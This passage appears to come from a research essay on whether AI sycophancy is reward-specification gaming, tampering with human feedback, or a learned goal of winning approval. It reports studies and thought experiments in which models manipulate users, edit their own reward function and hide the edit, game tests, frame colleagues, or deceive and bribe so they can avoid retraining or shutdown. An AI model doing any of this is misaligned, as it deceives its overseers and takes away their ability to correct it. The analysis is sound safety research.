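Everitt and colleagues also provide a test for whether a system has an *instrumental goal* to tamper. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. The test uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to its reward. In the gridworld, one path runs from the agent's first move to the values of $\Theta$ and on to the reward. For a chatbot that receives live ratings, a path runs from its reply to the user's standards, then to the thumbs-up, then to the reward.

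In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove the path rule for problems with a single decision. They compare the reward that a best possible policy would earn with the reward it would earn if one variable, such as the user's opinion, took the value that a different action would have given it, while everything else stayed the same. If the two rewards differ for every best possible policy, the system has an incentive to control that variable. In one of their examples, a recommender system earns reward from clicks. Emotional users may be easier to predict, so the recommender may raise its click rate by showing posts that stir strong emotions.

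The diagram can rule out an instrumental goal, but it cannot prove that one exists. An arrow means only that one thing can affect another, and the effect may be zero or too small to be worth pursuing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gets an average approval of 0.7 for each flattering reply. If it argues for boldness instead, it gets 0.3 for each of the first three replies and 0.9 for every later one, because the user has come to agree. Over five replies, flattery gets a total of 3.5 and changing the user's standard gets 2.7. Over ten replies, flattery gets 7.0 and changing the standard gets 7.2. The diagram has the same paths in both cases, but changing the user's standard gets more approval than flattery only in the longer conversation.

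In ordinary chatbot training, as long as the reward model stays fixed, the test rules out an instrumental goal to change raters, because no causal path runs from the replies through a human rater to the reward. Collecting new ratings restores that path if training rewards the policy for its effect on those ratings. Everitt and colleagues modeled agents that learn while they act. They expected many of their results to carry over in some form to training in separate phases, but left the details to later work.

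Even a finding that a system has no incentive to influence people depends on a correct diagram. Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggested rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, which in their diagram removes the incentive to change the user. *Discovering Agents* (2022) disputes this, arguing that whether the incentive is gone depends on how the developers obtained the user model. On one plausible reading, the recommender still adapts its behavior to the way its recommendations influence people. A system can also change people when it has nothing to gain from doing so. In a simulation in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), removing the incentive reduced the shift in users' preferences. However, preferences still drifted faster when users saw the same topic more often, which happened whenever the system predicted their interests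 accurately.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, used a simulation to test whether a learning system would exploit such a path. Their recommender made 30 suggestions to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned reward from clicks. One simulated user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and a 10% chance for each of the other sources. In the simulation, showing users articles from the opposing side made them more likely to click on their own side's articles later.

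With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. After that, they clicked more reliably on left-wing articles. The system learned to exploit this effect with every type of user except the centrist. The result shows that a standard learning method, with no instruction to manipulate anyone, can give up immediate reward to make a user easier to please. It is not evidence that real readers respond this way, because Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarizing effect into their simulated users.

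### The secure-feedback assumption

Reinforcement learning research usually assumes that the reward reaching the agent always matches the true reward, whatever the agent does, so tampering cannot happen. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) calls this the *secure-feedback assumption* and distinguishes it from the *accurate-feedback assumption*, which is that the feedback people give represents what they really want. Gaming becomes possible when feedback is inaccurate, and tampering when it is insecure. Kumar and colleagues assume accuracy so that they can study security separately.

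Their main example is a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. The assistant might get the user hooked on addictive games. The user's preferences would then be easier to predict and satisfy, and ratings would go up. To describe such cases, Kumar and colleagues place a corruption function $c$ between the true feedback $D$ and the feedback $\tilde{D}$ that the agent receives:

$$\tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$$

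$K$ is the question put to the person, such as how good the last action was. Since $c$ also depends on the state of the world $S$, which includes the person's state of mind, the agent can change the feedback by influencing the person. Under the secure-feedback assumption, $c$ would always return $D$ unchanged.

REALab is a simulated 3D world in which an agent collects apples. The agent receives its reward only through physical objects, such as a pair of blocks whose distance apart represents the reward's value. Pushing one block makes the reading wrong until the next reward is written, while pushing the other shifts all later readings. Kumar and colleagues intend the first to represent a temporary distortion of what a user reports, and the second a lasting change in what the user wants. In the experiments they describe, an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning went straight to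 the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. Moving the blocks changed its observed reward far more than any apple could.

In REALab, blocks are a crude substitute for people, and an agent can collect apples without touching the blocks. A chatbot, however, does its work by talking to the person who may rate it. Kumar and colleagues point out that accidental tampering is harder to avoid when a task requires conversation with the supervisor than when it involves only inanimate objects. A system that learns to predict people's reactions in order to help them can use the same knowledge to influence their feedback. Any physical barrier that kept the chatbot away from its raters would also keep it from doing its job. This overlap between doing the task and tampering may be the channel view's best argument for treating chatbots differently from the boat.

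### Whether flattery counts as tampering

Everitt and colleagues exclude the mere gaming of a reward function from their definition, which makes it hard to class ordinary flattery as a channel failure. If a user who has always enjoyed compliments gives one a thumbs-up, the reply has exploited the user's standard without changing it. The same applies to raters who mildly prefer agreement and to a frozen reward model that has learned their preference. The persuasive falsehoods that Sharma and colleagues showed to crowdworkers fit the channel view better, since they could mislead raters about the facts.

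Everitt and colleagues' discussion of social media supports the opposite view. They mention the hypothesis that recommendation systems influence users' emotions to generate more likes. If that is true, and the intended task is to serve useful content, they say that existing systems already tamper with their reward. A compliment also affects a user's emotions and can earn a thumbs-up, so it is not obvious why it would count only as gaming if the social media case counts as tampering.

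The answer may depend on whether developers regard the user's pleasure as part of the standard or as a disturbance of it. A company that wants happy users would include pleasure in the standard, so flattery would be gaming at worst. If the company wants considered judgments of quality, a rating that reflects a passing good mood is a faulty measurement. Kumar and colleagues lean toward the second option. For their personal assistant, they define corruption as any difference between the preferences a user reports and the user's idealized preferences before any manipulation, whether it comes from the user's mood or from biased information. This definition covers more flattery, but also errors the user would have made anyway. They say they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers from one that fails to preserve the conditions under which feedback works. We can often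 redescribe gaming as tampering by drawing the boundary of the reward process in a different place. Everitt and colleagues call input tampering a type of gaming.

The evidence that social media systems do this was also limited when these papers appeared. Kumar and colleagues cite experiments in which recommendations changed how much people said they enjoyed films and jokes. But most of the large studies of political polarization they reviewed found that algorithms had fairly mild effects, in both directions.

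Kasirzadeh and Evans object to this classification. A recommender's reward function still counts clicks correctly after the recommender has polarized the reader. Because the reader is part of the environment, Kasirzadeh and Evans call the interference "transition tampering", meaning that the system has changed how its environment responds to its actions. Their objection is strong when the reward is a simple count, but weaker for RLHF, where developers train the reward function on people's judgments and corrupting those judgments changes the function.

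Their other objection also applies to chatbots. The theory of reward-function tampering assumes an intended standard $\Theta_*$ that stays the same whatever the agent does, but people's interests change in response to what they see. A user might learn from a chatbot to judge business plans by their cash flow, and few people would want to restore the user's earlier standard. Kumar and colleagues refer to preferences "prior to any manipulation", which helps only if we can already tell manipulation from teaching.

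Some raters may not have a stable standard. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had people compare unfamiliar texts and then secretly swapped some of their choices. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. Wu concludes that the way researchers ask for preferences partly creates them. If so, there may be no well-defined $\Theta_*$ for a chatbot to corrupt. But people may also miss a swap because they care little about the texts, and they can still have firm views on other questions, such as whether a business should make money.

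The definition also depends on what the designers assumed, which they may never have spelled out. The typical assumption about feedback is that the agent does not tamper with it, but this doesn't specify what counts as tampering with a person's feedback. If the assumption is that the chatbot must not change its users' views, every useful answer counts as tampering. If it is only that the chatbot must not say anything false, the talk of boldness does not count as tampering.

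*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that a model can skew the preference data used to train it by linking an unrelated feature to the quality of its replies. The researchers deliberately trained a small language model so that, when a prompt contained the words "can you", its better replies tended to mention "AI" and its worse ones did not. A second model, GPT-4.1, then ranked the replies by helpfulness and harmlessness. When two replies were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But it ranked the better replies higher, and those tended to mention "AI", so training on the rankings raised the share of replies containing the word from 19% to 100%. Human raters produced a similar skew in the preference data. They preferred a reply with the word to one without it in 36% of their comparisons, and the reverse in only 1.3%.

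Hahm and colleagues call this tampering because the model's own outputs distorted the data that trained it. But those outputs did not have to mislead the raters or change their standards, and the raters may have judged every pair correctly. Under the definition from Everitt and colleagues, it is tampering only if the designers had assumed that quality and irrelevant habits would vary independently. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) uses the term more loosely, for failures in which optimization exploits the feedback channel and produces illusory gains, which could easily include flattery.

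The stricter definition requires evidence that a reply changed what raters knew or how they judged, which a rise in ratings cannot show. In its accounts of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said the model validated users' doubts and fueled their anger, which could have altered their state of mind when they rated it. But OpenAI did not report whether users' beliefs or standards had changed. The thumbs-up data are equally consistent with the model giving users more of what they already liked without changing either.

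## The case that sycophancy is an acquired goal of winning approval

The goal view places the fault in the trained model, whereas the objective view places it in the reward and the channel view places it in what happens to the rater. Training that rewards approval can produce a model that pursues approval, with flattery, deception and stronger measures as different ways to get it. In the business-plan example, a chatbot with this goal might praise one user's plan and give another user made-up sales figures, depending on which it expected to win approval. If both stopped working, it would try something else.

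This idea has shaped how researchers use the word "sycophancy." Sharma and colleagues defined it as seeking human approval in unwanted ways, and traced the definition partly to a 2021 essay by the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. But their experiments measured what models did and what raters preferred, not whether the models had approval as a goal. *Institutional AI* (2026) argues that because agreeing with people often earns better ratings than disagreeing, optimization gradually turns agreeableness into a "latent objective" of the model. The paper supports this with findings that sycophancy can increase with model size and with additional human-feedback training. But the mechanism that Shapira and colleagues derived would produce the same increase in a model with no goals. The case for a goal therefore rests mainly on arguments about what training is likely to produce.

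### Why training on approval might produce a model that seeks it

Cotra imagines an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child cannot check references and has to judge the candidates by how they perform in a trial. Cotra divides the candidates into saints, who want to look after the child's interests, sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, and schemers, who want the company for their own purposes. Any of them could pass the trial. If the child picks the most convincing business strategy, a sycophant can offer one that sounds good but would ruin the company. The child could instead hire whoever makes the decisions an eight-year-old would make, but then the company will probably fail because it is run on a child's judgment.

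Developers are in a similar position, because training selects models by their behavior. As in CoinRun, good results in training do not reveal which goal the model learned. A model that earns high ratings could be trying to help or trying to get high ratings.

Cotra's sycophants do more than flatter. A model that gives financial advice, and earns approval when its clients seem to be getting rich, might put their money into Ponzi schemes. A model that develops vaccines might secretly release pathogens it already knows how to treat. People would discover some of these acts and penalize them, but Cotra thought it unclear whether the penalties would make the model honest or teach it to hide such acts better.

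Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) explains why training might favor such a model. It follows an imaginary system called Alex, which a company trains on many kinds of tasks, with rewards that depend heavily on human judgment. Alex learns from the ratings what its raters believe and what they overlook. When the raters are wrong and Alex knows better, the true answer earns less reward than the one they expect. If the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have earned more by hiding or softening the discovery that the Earth goes around the Sun. Alex could also earn more by seeming kinder or more hardworking than it is.

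An honest policy loses reward in every such case, while a policy of doing whatever looks best to the raters, which Cotra calls "playing the training game", does not. Honesty would earn as much reward only if developers removed every case in which Alex could tell that dishonesty would earn more, and even then it would have no advantage.

Better raters would reduce the number of these cases, but in Cotra's view they would mostly change whom Alex had to impress. The essay's *Appendices* describe a chain of judges in which sixth-graders rate how honest Alex is with third-graders, ninth-graders rate how honest it is with sixth-graders, and so on. The hope is that Alex would learn to be honest with everyone, since somebody better informed might be judging. But the chain has to end, so Alex could act as though the best-informed people the company could plausibly hire were always rating it, and still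 gain by misleading them when it could.

The argument so far is about which strategy earns the most reward, and a model could follow that strategy without having approval as its goal. Cotra expects something like a goal to develop because the training is varied. Simple rules, such as praising every business plan, can work well for a model that sees the same few situations, but a model that constantly encounters unfamiliar ones does better if it works out what would earn the most reward in each.

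*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) says that a model plans toward an internally represented goal if it consistently chooses its behavior by predicting whether it will lead to some favored outcome. The paper's main assumption is that, other things being equal, a model is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal is correlated with reward. If raters often reward answers because of their own false beliefs, telling the truth is less consistently correlated with reward than being "maximally convincing to humans", so the model is more likely to learn the goal of being convincing.

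They also describe how a model could become fixed on the feedback mechanism and aim, for example, at the number a supervisor records. This could happen even if every rating were correct, because a model can get a high reward under any standard by interfering with the record.

Ngo and colleagues also expect goals to extend beyond the situations in which a model learned them. People evolved to seek the approval of those around them, and some now use social media to seek it from strangers across the world. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions in English, and it also followed them in French, which suggests that it had learned a fairly general idea of obedience. A model that learned an equally general goal of winning approval could pursue it in ways that no rater had ever rewarded.

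Human evolution also gives an argument against the goal view. Cotra points out that evolution selected people for having many surviving offspring, yet most people don't try to have as many children as they can. They care about things that used to help with that, such as friendship and useful skills. Training that selects for approval could likewise give a model the goal of agreeing or being polite, without the goal of winning approval.

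### Correct feedback that fits more than one goal

In the strict form of goal failure, raters make no mistakes. *Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah, Varma and colleagues, defines it as a case in which a model behaves as though it were optimizing an unintended goal "despite receiving correct feedback during training". The definition sets three conditions on the model's behavior in a new situation. The model must still be capable of the intended task, meaning that a little extra tuning would make it perform well. Its behavior must not fit the intended goal. It must also fit some other goal, so a model that breaks down does not count.

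The definition doesn't require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything. In one experiment, an agent was trained in a setting where it earned points only for visiting colored spheres in the right order, which it could learn by following an expert bot. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed that bot too, even though it could observe that it was losing points.

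Their example closest to approval-seeking is hypothetical. A company trains a coding model to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Programmers compare pairs of requests and merge those that are good enough, and a reward model learns from their comparisons. The company wants useful code, but the coding model has acquired the goal of getting people to click "merge". At first, the best way to get clicks is to write useful code, so nobody can tell the two goals apart.

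As the model learns more about the world and its place in it, it finds other ways to win approval. It hacks into computers to run copies of itself, the copies steal billions of dollars, and the model uses the money to bribe people to merge whatever it submits. Shah and colleagues consider this particular story quite implausible. They use it to illustrate how a model can win approval by being useful throughout training, then win it without being useful once bribery becomes possible.

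In the CoinRun game, researchers could separate the two goals by moving the coin in a few training levels, so that an agent that ran past it earned nothing. This remedy is harder to apply to approval. As long as clicks are the reward, a model that seeks clicks will never earn less than an equally skilled model that seeks to be useful. The company could have experts check the merged code months later and revise the rewards. But Cotra argues that a model could then aim for the reward after the last revision, which would mean seeking the approval of whoever checks last.

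### When the raters reward flattery

The merge-button case fits the strict definition only if the programmers judged the code correctly during training. Raters who reward flattery do not meet that condition. To see the difference this makes, suppose users show a chatbot 100 business plans, 80 sound and 20 with a fatal flaw. An honest chatbot praises the sound plans and points out the flaw in each of the others. An approval-seeking chatbot predicts what each user wants to hear and says it. The table shows how many thumbs-up each chatbot would receive from two hypothetical groups of users.

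| Users | Honest chatbot | Approval-seeking chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Careful users, who reward honesty about all 20 flawed plans | 100 | 100 |
| Flattered users, who reward praise for 15 of the 20 flawed plans | 85 | 100 |

The careful users' feedback is correct but does not determine which chatbot training will produce. If training produces the approval-seeker, and that chatbot later flatters people who are easier to please, its flattery is goal misgeneralization under the strict definition. The flattered users' feedback favors the approval-seeker by 15 thumbs-up. A chatbot that learns from this feedback to seek approval has learned what those users rewarded, so its flattery is not goal misgeneralization, even though nobody intended that goal.

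Shah and colleagues draw the same distinction between specification gaming, where the feedback is incorrect, and goal misgeneralization, where it is underspecified, meaning that several goals are consistent with it. They separate the *ideal objective* that designers have in mind from the *design objective* used in training and the *revealed objective* that best describes what the system does. With the flattered users, the ideal objective is an honest assessment, while the design and revealed objectives are both approval, so the mismatch arose before the chatbot learned anything. Shah and colleagues were unsure whether one real language model was a case of goal misgeneralization, because its raters might have preferred the answers in question.

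This rules out the strict label for much of what people call sycophancy. If raters favored a certain kind of flattery during training, a model that keeps flattering similar people in that way has not misgeneralized. The label can still fit a chatbot that was trained by experts who caught every flaw, but starts to flatter when its users catch fewer.

The acquired-goal explanation can also fit when a model adopts means that raters never rewarded. The flattered users gave a thumbs-up to praise and no feedback on bribery. Their ratings are consistent with a chatbot that praises plans and with one that does whatever earns a thumbs-up, but only the second would start offering bribes. The users' errors would explain the flattery, and the way the chatbot generalized would explain the bribes. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) accepts this kind of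 combination, in which developers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then also generalizes it in an undesirable way.

Whether the bribes would be a failure of generalization is open to dispute. Cotra argues that a model that seized control of its rewards would be generalizing well, because it would be applying its skills to the task it had always been trained on. Bengio and colleagues say that reward tampering can be thought of as a kind of goal misgeneralization, but they also argue that it is the only correct way for a reward-maximizing system to generalize. They compare it to a bear cub that is trained to do tricks for fish and, once grown, realizes it can take the fish from its trainer's hands. If the aim was to teach it tricks, the bear has learned the wrong lesson, even though taking the fish is a correct way to get fish.

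### Wanting approval, needing it, and agreeing out of habit

A model might value approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Ngo's essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* defines the difference using the model's internal estimates of how valuable outcomes are. A *final goal* is an internally represented feature of outcomes that stays strongly correlated with these estimates when other features are held constant. If the correlation becomes much weaker, the feature is an *instrumental goal*.

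To apply this to a chatbot, we could compare its estimates for outcomes in which the user does and does not approve, while keeping constant whether the developers keep using the chatbot unchanged. If the estimates are the same, approval was only a means of staying in use. Such estimates are hard to find inside a model, and Ngo did not know whether GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, made them at all.

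Cotra's schemers seek approval as a means to another goal. In one scenario, a model that designs drugs becomes motivated to understand physics and chemistry, because early in training a better understanding nearly always led to better drugs. It later realizes that people are training it and would change its motivation if it put its curiosity first. So it designs drugs as well as it can until people can no longer control it. Ngo and colleagues call this deceptive alignment. High reward makes people more likely to trust and deploy such a model, and makes training less likely to change its goals.

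A sycophant and a schemer could behave identically throughout training, but their behavior would diverge once people could no longer retrain them or shut them down. The schemer could then stop pleasing people. The sycophant, which values approval for its own sake, would still need people to approve, or at least to keep believing that it was doing well, so it might take control of everything they could see of its work.

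A chatbot with a habit of agreeing is simpler than either. It agrees with a user's claim because training strengthened that response, without predicting the rating. According to Cotra, people who are optimistic about AI risk often expect advanced models to act largely out of habit, or to have goals confined to particular contexts. Shah and colleagues' definition of a goal can apply to any model that performs the corresponding task well, which could include one with a very effective habit. Ngo and colleagues' definition requires the model to choose its behavior by predicting outcomes.

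Even misleading a rater does not require a goal of winning approval. Ngo and colleagues describe a system that OpenAI and DeepMind researchers trained with human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grabbing to its raters. The system could have found that position by trial and error, without representing its raters in any way.

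A model can also manipulate someone for a reason other than approval. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants where a user named Alice liked to meet her friends. During the pandemic, Alice asks for a video call instead. The assistant falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease, and she agrees to go to the restaurant. The assistant's unintended goal is the restaurant meeting, and Alice's approval is useful only because it makes the meeting possible.

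### What happens when the judge changes

If sycophancy is an acquired goal of winning approval, a model's flattery should depend on who is judging it. The clearest test is to make the judge someone other than the user. In the *Appendices*, Cotra discusses training in which Alex talks to a Democrat while a Republican evaluates its answers, or talks to people who believe the Earth is flat while better-informed people rate its honesty. A model with a goal of winning approval should follow the judge's opinions in these cases, whereas a habit of agreeing should lead it to follow the user's.

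The table applies this to the founder with a fatally flawed business plan. The assumptions are that the founder likes praise, the investor wants to hear about flaws, and the chatbot knows who will rate its reply.

| What the chatbot has learned | The founder rates the reply | A skeptical investor rates the reply | Nobody will rate the reply or retrain the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be useful | Names the flaw | Names the flaw | Names the flaw |
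| A habit of agreeing with users | Praises the plan | Praises the plan | Praises the plan |
| To win approval for its own sake | Praises the plan | Names the flaw | Praises the plan if the founder's unrecorded approval matters to it |
| To win approval for the sake of another aim | Praises the plan | Names the flaw | Does whatever serves the other aim |

Only the goal view predicts that a model will change its tactics as soon as it learns that someone else is judging, with no new training. The objective view by itself predicts that the model will keep doing what past raters rewarded until developers retrain it. The channel view is about whether a reply corrupts the judge's feedback, not whether the model adapts to the judge.

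According to Cotra, a capable model would pick up cues about its evaluators' knowledge, politics and biases. Some researchers hope that training with many different raters would make their biases cancel out, but the model could often guess which kind of rater it had. When it couldn't, it might act less manipulatively, or it might use tactics that work on nearly everyone, such as flattery. A chatbot that flatters every user in the same way could therefore be acting from habit or seeking approval without knowing who will judge it.

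On the goal view, a model may also turn to new methods when its old ones fail. Cotra's examples include editing the records that evaluators see, sending them a fake instruction to press "thumbs up" as an attention check, and bribing an employee to change the rewards. Cotra considered these more speculative than playing on people's biases. Raters may not recognize subtle manipulation as bad, but they would penalize a bribe heavily if they discovered it, so a model seeking long-term reward might not take the risk. The absence of bribery is therefore only weak evidence that a model isn't seeking approval.

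A change of tactics is not conclusive evidence of an approval-seeking goal either. A chatbot trained with both Democratic and Republican raters could have learned a separate habit for each, and cues in the prompt could trigger the right one. The evidence would be stronger if the model adapted to a judge whose tastes it had read about but never been trained to satisfy, especially if it tried a tactic that no rater had rewarded. Experiments on reward-seeking come close to this test by changing what a model believes about its grader.

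A model can adapt in this way only if it knows something about its own situation. In 2022, Cotra thought existing models lacked the creativity and self-knowledge to play the training game. Ngo and colleagues later asked a 2023 version of GPT-4 difficult questions on subjects such as its own architecture and training, and it answered 85% correctly. A model could use such knowledge to work out what a new judge wants to hear, but it could also have the knowledge and still agree with people out of habit.

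## The case that one episode can fall in several categories

The objective, the feedback channel and the learned goal can all be at fault in one episode. Suppose users give a thumbs-up when a chatbot praises their bad business plans. This is an objective failure, because the ratings reward flattery. The chatbot learns from those ratings to do whatever earns a thumbs-up, which is a goal failure. Later it gets access to the company's ratings database and rewrites the ratings, which is a channel failure. All three failures contributed to the rewritten ratings, so no single one explains them.

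On this view, the categories name stages or contributing causes, so several can apply to the same episode. Safety researchers at DeepMind took this position in a 2022 review of published accounts of how misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. They wrote that specification gaming and goal misgeneralization are not mutually exclusive, and they classed five of the accounts, including Cotra's, as involving both. They added that those accounts would still hold if one of the two causes were absent.

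### From political flattery to an edited reward function

The best-known evidence that one failure can lead to another comes from an experiment by Denison and colleagues, which Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) summarizes. They trained a language model from the Claude 2 generation on a curriculum of environments that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. In the first, the model could earn reward by echoing a user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared finished.

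At the end, the researchers gave the model access to what they presented as its own training code, including a function that computed its reward. They tested the model in this environment but never trained it there. They also told it that it was in training and gave it a hidden scratchpad where it could plan without oversight.

After learning to flatter, the model sometimes altered checklists, and after learning to alter checklists, it occasionally edited its reward function, in each case without training on the new behavior. In a few trials, it also edited a test that would have exposed the change to its reward function.

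| Training | Trials | Edited the reward function | Also covered its tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full curriculum | 32,768 | 45 (0.14%) | 7 (0.02%) |
| Helpfulness only | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |

At the curriculum model's rate, the helpfulness-only model would have edited the function about 137 times, so chance does not explain the difference.

The researchers then tried two remedies. Adding ordinary training for helpful, honest and harmless answers did not significantly change the rate of tampering. Training the model out of its sycophancy substantially reduced tampering in two versions of the curriculum, and also reduced how often the model covered it up. But the retrained model still tampered significantly more than a model that had never been through the curriculum, so removing the sycophancy it learned first did not fully undo what it learned later.

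The 45 edits are weaker evidence of reward-seeking than the word "tampering" suggests. The researchers had asked the model only to find out how many rounds of training had taken place. The reward function it found always returned −10, and in many trials the model concluded that the code was broken and tried to repair it, sometimes telling the user. The researchers later added to their paper that some of the model's reasoning looked malicious, some looked benign and some was confused. Still, the helpfulness-only model never edited the function for any reason, so the curriculum had made the model more likely to interfere with its reward.

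The experiment also doesn't show that flattery alone leads to tampering, because the curriculum had rewarded falsified records as well. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, altering a checklist to make unfinished work look finished is already input tampering. In its last step, the model went from falsifying what an evaluator sees to changing how the evaluator scores, which is a smaller change than going from political flattery to editing code. And since the reward function was a file, the experiment doesn't directly test whether a model would try to change a person's standards.

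### How two laboratories describe the experiment

Anthropic puts the whole sequence in one category, specification gaming. It counts sycophancy and the circling boat as examples, and calls reward tampering a "more troubling form" of the same thing. Leike and colleagues, by contrast, had separated gaming from tampering because the two need different remedies.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) instead presents the experiment as a combination of specification gaming and goal misgeneralization. The specification gaming arose because the training incorrectly rewarded flattery. The training gave no feedback on editing a reward function, so whether the model would do that depended on how it generalized.

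Anthropic and DeepMind agree about what the model did, but Anthropic groups the model's actions by what they have in common, and DeepMind groups them by how they arose. DeepMind's approach is more useful for deciding what to repair, but it applies the term "goal misgeneralization" more broadly. The strict definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* requires the training feedback to be correct, which it wasn't here because the curriculum deliberately rewarded cheating. DeepMind's 2025 definition requires only that the unintended goal be consistent with the training data.

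A small change to an example can add a second cause under these definitions. In the 2022 version of the merge-button example, programmers merged code that was good enough, and the model's later bribery illustrated goal misgeneralization alone. In a similar example in the 2025 document, the model earns reward for all deployed code, even code with subtle problems, so DeepMind lists incorrect training inputs as a possible cause alongside the model's unintended goal.

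*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also offers two possible reasons for ordinary sycophancy. One is an incorrect input to training, because raters favored replies that matched their views. The other is flawed cognition, in which part of the model infers what the user thinks and lets this influence its assessment. DeepMind concedes that the two categories "may not be clearly separable". Here, the flawed cognition may just be the form in which the model stores what it learned from the raters' preferences. Any trained behavior has both a history in training and a mechanism inside the model, so listing both does not establish that two things went wrong.

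*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalog of hazards from general-purpose AI, classifies the experiment in a third way. It lists "specification gaming generalizing to reward tampering" as a separate risk source from goal misgeneralization.

### How far reward hacking spreads

A chain of stages is a useful explanation only if one stage tends to lead to the next. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that when models learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning, they then misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models. In one version, they used a prompt that described three ways to cheat and asked the models not to use them.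 All four models still learned to cheat under most training settings.

The wider misbehavior was much less consistent. After one training run, a small Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of trials testing for that behavior. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, became only slightly more misaligned when the prompt described the cheats, and less misaligned in a version that added training documents about them. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also found that misalignment increased after a model learned to cheat in a simple coding environment. Training in environments that were harder to cheat in led to less misalignment, which suggests the cheating itself was partly responsible.

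Even the spread of cheating from one coding problem to another seems to depend on the model. In fine-tuning experiments, EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that cheating spread much more readily in GPT-OSS models than in Qwen 3 models.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues looked for a similar spread in models that developers had trained for ordinary use. They compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which included mathematics and coding problems. In each pair, the later model gamed its specifications 32% to 170% more often. Averaged across models, gaming rose by 301% on coding tasks and 43% on other tasks. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

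One of the tests outside coding places the model in customer service, with instructions to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The model games the test by sending the link less often to angry customers than to friendly ones. This skews the ratings the company receives, so a model could corrupt a feedback channel without changing any rater's opinion of the service.

The evidence that sycophancy in particular leads to worse behavior is thin. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, fine-tuned models to be more sycophantic. The models became more sensitive to signs that someone was evaluating them, which is not in itself worse behavior. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), training models to give consistent answers reliably suppressed reward hacking and amplified sycophancy. The proposed explanation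 is that agreeing with the user is one coherent strategy that works almost everywhere, whereas reward hacks are narrow tricks, such as exploiting a particular test case. If sycophancy and reward hacking were early and late signs of a single disposition, we would expect training that weakens one to weaken the other.

### Whether each stage's contribution can be measured

The stage view usually fits the causal history. But if every failure involves a flawed reward, a learned disposition and an opportunity to act on it, knowing that an episode has several causes doesn't help developers decide which to repair first. They also need to know how much each stage contributed.

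Assigning each cause a percentage share may be impossible, because the causes can depend on each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model tampers 20 times in 10,000 trials. It would tamper once if its ratings were accurate, and twice if a different training method made it generalize less broadly. Better ratings would therefore prevent 95% of the tampering, and narrower generalization 90%. These figures add up to more than 100% because most of the tampering requires both causes. A developer can still use them to compare what each repair would achieve with what it would cost.

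Researchers can estimate such effects by testing a model before and after each stage, although the choice of measure matters. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* separates how firmly a model holds an answer from how far a user's claim moves it. The model's lead is the difference between the log-probability of its own answer and that of the answer the user suggests. The push is the amount by which the claim reduces that lead:

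$$\text{push} = \text{lead before the claim} - \text{lead after the claim}$$

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the user's claim pushes it by at least the original answer's lead. Suppose a base model's original answer leads by 1 and the claim pushes the model by 2, so it switches. After further training, the lead is 3 and the push is still 2, so the model keeps its answer. Someone who counted only switches would conclude that the later training had reduced the user's influence, even though the claim moves the model as far as before.

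Golechha and colleagues found a similar problem in their own experiment. In one version, they trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents to teach them about the cheats. This made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. Anyone who tested only the finished models would have attributed some of the documents' effect to the reward.

The learned disposition is the hardest stage to measure, because it is inside the model. Baek and colleagues examined a model's internal activity while it processed responses in which a model behaves better when it believes it is being monitored. They could not tell whether sycophancy toward researchers or strategic deception better explained those responses. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues instead trained copies of a model to hold opposite beliefs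 about what its grader rewards, then compared the copies' behavior. On one coding-style choice, the gap between copies was 33 percentage points for an ordinary GPT-OSS model and 86 for a version trained to cheat. A second model trained to cheat showed a much smaller change.

Defenders of the stage view can reply that developers don't need to know exactly how much each stage contributed, because different stages need different repairs. Better ratings can stop the reward from favoring flattery, but they don't stop the model from editing an unlocked file, and locking the file doesn't reduce the flattery.

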